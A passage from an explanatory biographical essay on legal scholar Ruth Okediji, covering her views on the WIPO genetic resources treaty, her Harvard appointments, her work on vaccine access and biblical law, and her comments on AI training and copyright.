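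This narrow scope was also a way to get the treaty adopted. Supporters could present disclosure as protection for the patent system, since an examiner who knows where a plant came from can more easily recognize when a claimed invention isn't new. Okediji warns that celebrating the treaty as a break with ordinary IP law will make established interests resist it more.

She doubts that the treaty will work well in practice. Few communities can monitor patent filings around the world or pay for a lawsuit. Researchers can also download a plant's genetic sequence without handling the plant, which makes it easier to avoid sharing benefits. Patent offices in rich countries would do most of the enforcement, but those countries are the least likely to join. She does value the treaty's recognition of Indigenous peoples and local communities. It is the first WIPO IP treaty to mention them, though they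 can attend its governing assembly only as observers.

Oguamanam (2025) is more hopeful in *The WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*. He calls the treaty a significant milestone and sees it as part of a wider set of agreements bringing traditional knowledge into the IP system. Okediji accepts that the agreements overlap but insists that traditional knowledge is not the treaty's subject. Both worry about the countries that opposed disclosure, whose applicants hold most of the relevant patents. Oguamanam wants to keep those countries involved so that they do not abandon the treaty. Because both are judging their own work, Okediji's doubts are more persuasive than the praise either of them gives.

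Nigeria was one of 30 states that signed the treaty on the day it was adopted, according to WIPO (2024). A signature does not bind a state, and the treaty needs fifteen ratifications or accessions to enter into force. Peru's ratification on 8 July 2026 (WIPO, 2026) was the fourth. Uganda and Albania were among those that had already ratified. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) describes delegates that month as worried about the treaty's future. Wendland, in *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, has called for a core group of friendly countries to bring it into force and defend it against attempts to undermine it.

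## What has she done at Harvard since 2017?

Okediji spent the 2015–16 academic year at Harvard Law School as the Hieken Visiting Professor in Patent Law, and returned as a tenured professor in July 2017. In the school's announcement, the dean, Martha Minow, praised Okediji for combining theory with practical work on national laws and treaties, and mentioned her expertise in Christian legal theory. Okediji said she wanted to study global justice and human development "through the lens of faith". Her earlier posts had not visibly involved religion, but she soon had a programme devoted to it at Harvard.

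The school promised her an endowed chair but did not name it at the time. It is unclear exactly when she received the Jeremiah Smith, Jr. chair, but a December 2018 magazine profile listed on her Berkman Klein Center page gives her that title, so she had it within eighteen months of arriving.

She has taught first-year contracts and a course on IP, as she had planned. In autumn 2020 she taught patent law with William Fisher, one of her former teachers. She has also taught legal ethics.

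### Director, co-director or board member?

The Berkman Klein Center is Harvard's research centre on the internet, technology and society. It also hosts visiting fellows and holds public events. Harvard has described Okediji as a member of the centre's board of directors, a director and a co-director.

These appear to be three names for one job. In April 2017 the law school announced that she would join the board. The Harvard Crimson's *Ruth Okediji to Join Law School Faculty, Berkman Klein Center* covered the same appointment and gave her title as co-director. Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist, and Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, became co-directors with her. Most of the board's members seem to be professors who guide the centre's research alongside their teaching. Urs Gasser, the centre's executive director, expected her knowledge of poorer countries to strengthen its work abroad.

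Okediji told The Harvard Crimson that she hoped to promote rules that would "greatly expand access to information in developing countries", especially where internet access was under threat or few people were online. She also wanted to study how internet regulation affects people's lives in Africa.

Some of her work at the centre has followed from that aim. In September 2022 the centre held a discussion with Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, which it lists among her events. Publishers were suing the Archive over "controlled digital lending", in which a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one reader at a time. The Archive relied on fair use, but federal courts rejected that defence in 2023 and on appeal in 2024. A specific exception for digital lending would have made a library in that position safer, and Okediji has long argued that copyright treaties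 should do more for libraries.

### Who can make a vaccine?

Her best-documented project at the centre is Global Access in Action, a group that tries to get life-saving drugs to more people. She joined Fisher in leading it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ruth Okediji joins Global Access in Action as Co-Director*. The announcement is undated, but it mentions her selection for a 2018 teaching post as recent news, so it probably dates from 2017 or 2018.

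Global Access in Action does research and advises drug companies on how to reach poorer patients. It presents itself as neutral and tries to bring companies, governments and charities together. The UN medicines panel on which Okediji had just served took a different approach, and the industry's trade associations had opposed its mandate.

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend many intellectual property obligations for COVID-19 products. In *Waiving COVID vaccine patent rights*, published in Harvard Law Today in May 2021, Fisher and Okediji said they thought a waiver was needed but was unlikely to help in the short term, because poorer countries had long been denied the ability to make complex drugs.

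A waiver removes a legal obstacle, but a manufacturer still needs a factory, trained staff and raw materials. A patent also seldom contains everything the manufacturer needs to know, and companies keep much of the rest secret. In a paper for the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, Fisher and Okediji therefore proposed changes to international rules that would help developing countries build up their own production. They pointed out that countries with endemic tuberculosis and malaria face the same problem every day.

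Opponents of the waiver also argued that patents should be left alone because few countries could make the vaccines. Fisher and Okediji largely agreed that few could, but concluded that countries needed both the legal freedom and the capacity to manufacture them. Cost is a harder problem for their plan, because a new plant needs regular orders to survive. In 2022 the South African company Aspen won the right to sell a COVID vaccine under its own brand but received no orders for it.

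In June 2022 WTO members agreed to a much narrower measure than India and South Africa had wanted. For five years, developing countries could more easily authorise production of patented COVID vaccines, but companies did not have to share their know-how.

Okediji thinks the problem extends beyond poor countries. The Berkman Klein Center's *Waiving COVID vaccine patent rights* (2021) quotes her describing access to medicines as "the ultra-rich versus everyone else". In January 2024 she discussed the Biden administration's plan to use "march-in" rights against high American drug prices. These rights let the government license other manufacturers to use patents from federally funded research. She also co-wrote a 2024 article in *JAMA Oncology* on fairer access to cancer drugs.

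### A short term in African studies

In August 2023, Harvard chose Okediji to direct its Center for African Studies, as Lourenco reported in *Ruth Okediji Named Faculty Director of the Center for African Studies*. The center connects scholars of Africa across the university, offers students internships and study abroad, and has an office in Johannesburg. Alan Garber, then Harvard's provost, told Harvard Law School that her work with governments and institutions in Africa made her an ideal choice to expand the center.

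Okediji directed the Harvard Center for African Studies for just under a year, while her predecessor had served for seven. In June 2024 Harvard appointed Zoe Marks, a lecturer in public policy, to succeed her. Goncalves gave no reason for the change in *Zoe Marks Named Director of Harvard Center for African Studies*. Marks still held the post in August 2026, according to the Harvard Center for African Studies (2026).

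Okediji had recently joined the board of Creative Commons when Harvard hired her, but it is unclear whether she is still a member. Creative Commons still has a profile of her online, but it is outdated. It gives her Minnesota title and lists her 2017 book as forthcoming, so it isn't evidence that she is still on the board. Her Harvard biography does not mention the board.

### Biblical law and justice

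In November 2018 Okediji launched the law school's Program on Biblical Law and Christian Legal Studies, and she is still its faculty director. It sponsors lectures, writing prizes and fellowships, and has had a theologian in residence. Two of its staff came from Minnesota's Intellectual Property and Development Program, which had advised governments on IP and competition law.

Biblical law includes the rules on debt, property, punishment and the treatment of the poor in the first books of the Bible. Okediji said she knew of no other law school with a programme on it. In Harvard Law School's *Gantt named executive director of Program on Biblical Law and Christian Legal*, she defended the subject partly on the ground that biblical law influenced English law, from which much American law derives. She also called it "powerfully relevant" to human rights, race relations, criminal justice and climate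 change.

The historical argument could persuade someone with no religious belief, since law students also read Roman law without wanting to bring it back. The Program on Biblical Law and Christian Legal Studies now says that it prepares leaders "to draw upon biblical truth in shaping law", a broader aim that a student need not share to accept the history.

Okediji also co-directs Christianity & The Common Good, which her programme runs jointly with Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. It seems to have started in 2025 and supervises research on how Christianity relates to subjects such as government, the environment and artificial intelligence (AI).

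In a speech at Brigham Young University in January 2024, she gave her fullest public account of how her faith relates to her work. She called herself "fully an academic and fully a person of faith" (Church News, *Embrace faith in the public sphere, invites Harvard professor speaking at BYU*, 2024). She described religious freedom as a legal immunity from state interference. She values the protection it gives to private worship, but thinks it can also confine faith to private life, so that believers have to leave part of themselves behind when they go to work or take part in politics.

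She also said that by embracing religious freedom "indiscriminately", believers had contributed to "the insulation of the state from moral accountability for its choices" (The Daily Universe, *Harvard professor shares her faith and thoughts on religious freedom*, 2024). She bases her view of human dignity on the commandment to love God, which she believes leads people to love others and care about their welfare. At another event, she said that people who think faith applies "to poverty, to injustice, to unfairness" must be bold about it in universities (Deseret News, 2024).

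One of Okediji's courses, *Christianity in Contemporary Society*, centres on whether religion can legitimately guide politics and law in a plural society. An argument from scripture gives citizens who don't share the faith little reason to agree. Much of her intellectual property work avoids this difficulty. Her case for copyright exceptions in education rests on economic theories of growth, so readers can assess it without sharing her religious beliefs.

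Some of her writing combines Christian thought with law. Christianity & The Common Good lists her 2022 article *Is the Public Domain Just?*, whose subtitle links biblical stewardship to legal protection for traditional knowledge. The public domain is everything anyone may use because no IP right covers it. Traditional knowledge often ends up there because it is old and has no single author, and a company can then use it without paying the community that preserved it. She was already writing about stewardship in her 1995 article. She has also written a chapter on Christianity and the law of biotechnology for a 2023 Oxford handbook.

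She is open about her faith with students, and has spoken of praying for them and for more Christians to come to Harvard. One former student told Deseret News that she did not impose her faith. The newspaper belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and its article is admiring, so it is unlikely to quote students who felt differently.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is a smaller part of her public work, and she has raised questions in much of her work on it without taking a position. Her seminar *Christian Legal Perspectives* covers the regulation of technology, mainly AI, along with criminal justice, race relations and human rights. Her speaker biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference, describes her as a member of the American Bar Association's Committee on Law and Artificial Intelligence.

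In April 2023 Okediji joined the legal scholars Faith Majekolagbe and Michael Geist for the Berkman Klein Center's *Copyright, Text Mining and AI Training*, a discussion that dealt particularly with Canada and African countries. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large bodies of material. Training AI models on huge collections of text and images normally involves copying, and much of the material is under copyright. The subject is close to her work on copyright exceptions, because a country with a closed list of permitted uses may have no rule that allows mining.

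On 30 October 2023 she moderated a forum on generative AI at Harvard Law School, which the school described a few days later in *Intellectual property experts discuss fair use in the age of AI*. She asked what was new about AI for copyright and whether owners should be able to sue over the copying. Pamela Samuelson replied that American courts had generally accepted copying to extract information, though she expected them to struggle with training on pirated books. Justin Hughes, who has written with Okediji on international IP, argued that building large language models involves copying that infringes copyright, but neither his view nor Samuelson's can be attributed to Okediji.

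In July 2024, Okediji commented on the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. In the Berkman Klein Center's *European AI Act Training Disclosures Expose US Copyright Risks* (2024), she said that European markets are regulated explicitly for human welfare, whereas in America "we innovate first and then we figure out the consequences". This sounds like criticism of American practice, but it isn't a view on whether unlicensed training breaks copyright law.

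Okediji makes her most developed argument about AI in about two pages of her 2025 article on the GRATK Treaty. Communities that want to stop outsiders from patenting their remedies need written evidence that the remedies are old. India built the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library to provide it after the turmeric dispute. But once a remedy is digitized, a company can scrape it and train a language model on it. Okediji worries that the information will survive while its spiritual and communal meaning is lost. Communities must therefore choose between leaving their knowledge undocumented and exposing it.

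Synthetic biology raises a similar problem with genetic sequences, which researchers can download without sharing any benefits. The treaty's disclosure rule addresses neither problem well because it applies only to patent applicants. A company whose chatbot repeats a healer's recipe has nothing to disclose unless it applies for a patent.

Okediji wants community control over data, enforceable duties to share benefits, and systems that record where digital knowledge came from. She does not explain how anyone would trace one remedy through a model trained on billions of documents. India's library is also an imperfect example, since for years India gave access mainly to patent offices under confidentiality agreements. That shows a community or government can sometimes document knowledge without publishing it. One of her footnotes describes a more direct case of community control, in which developers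 in Brazil paused the release of their prototype writing assistant for the Guarani Mbya language when elders objected to putting their language and culture online.

### The Barry Prize

In 2023 Okediji received the Barry Prize for Distinguished Intellectual Achievement from the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, which was then new and is separate from the much older American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The academy gives the prize to scholars in many fields for outstanding contributions to knowledge and culture, so the award recognises her scholarship as a whole.

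The ASU+GSV biography lists other honours without dates. The Harvard Women's Law Association has twice given her its Shatter the Ceiling Award. Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on copyright and internet policy, gave her its IP3 Award for contributions to the IP field. She also sits on the board of International Justice Mission, a Christian organisation that works against slavery and violence towards poor people.
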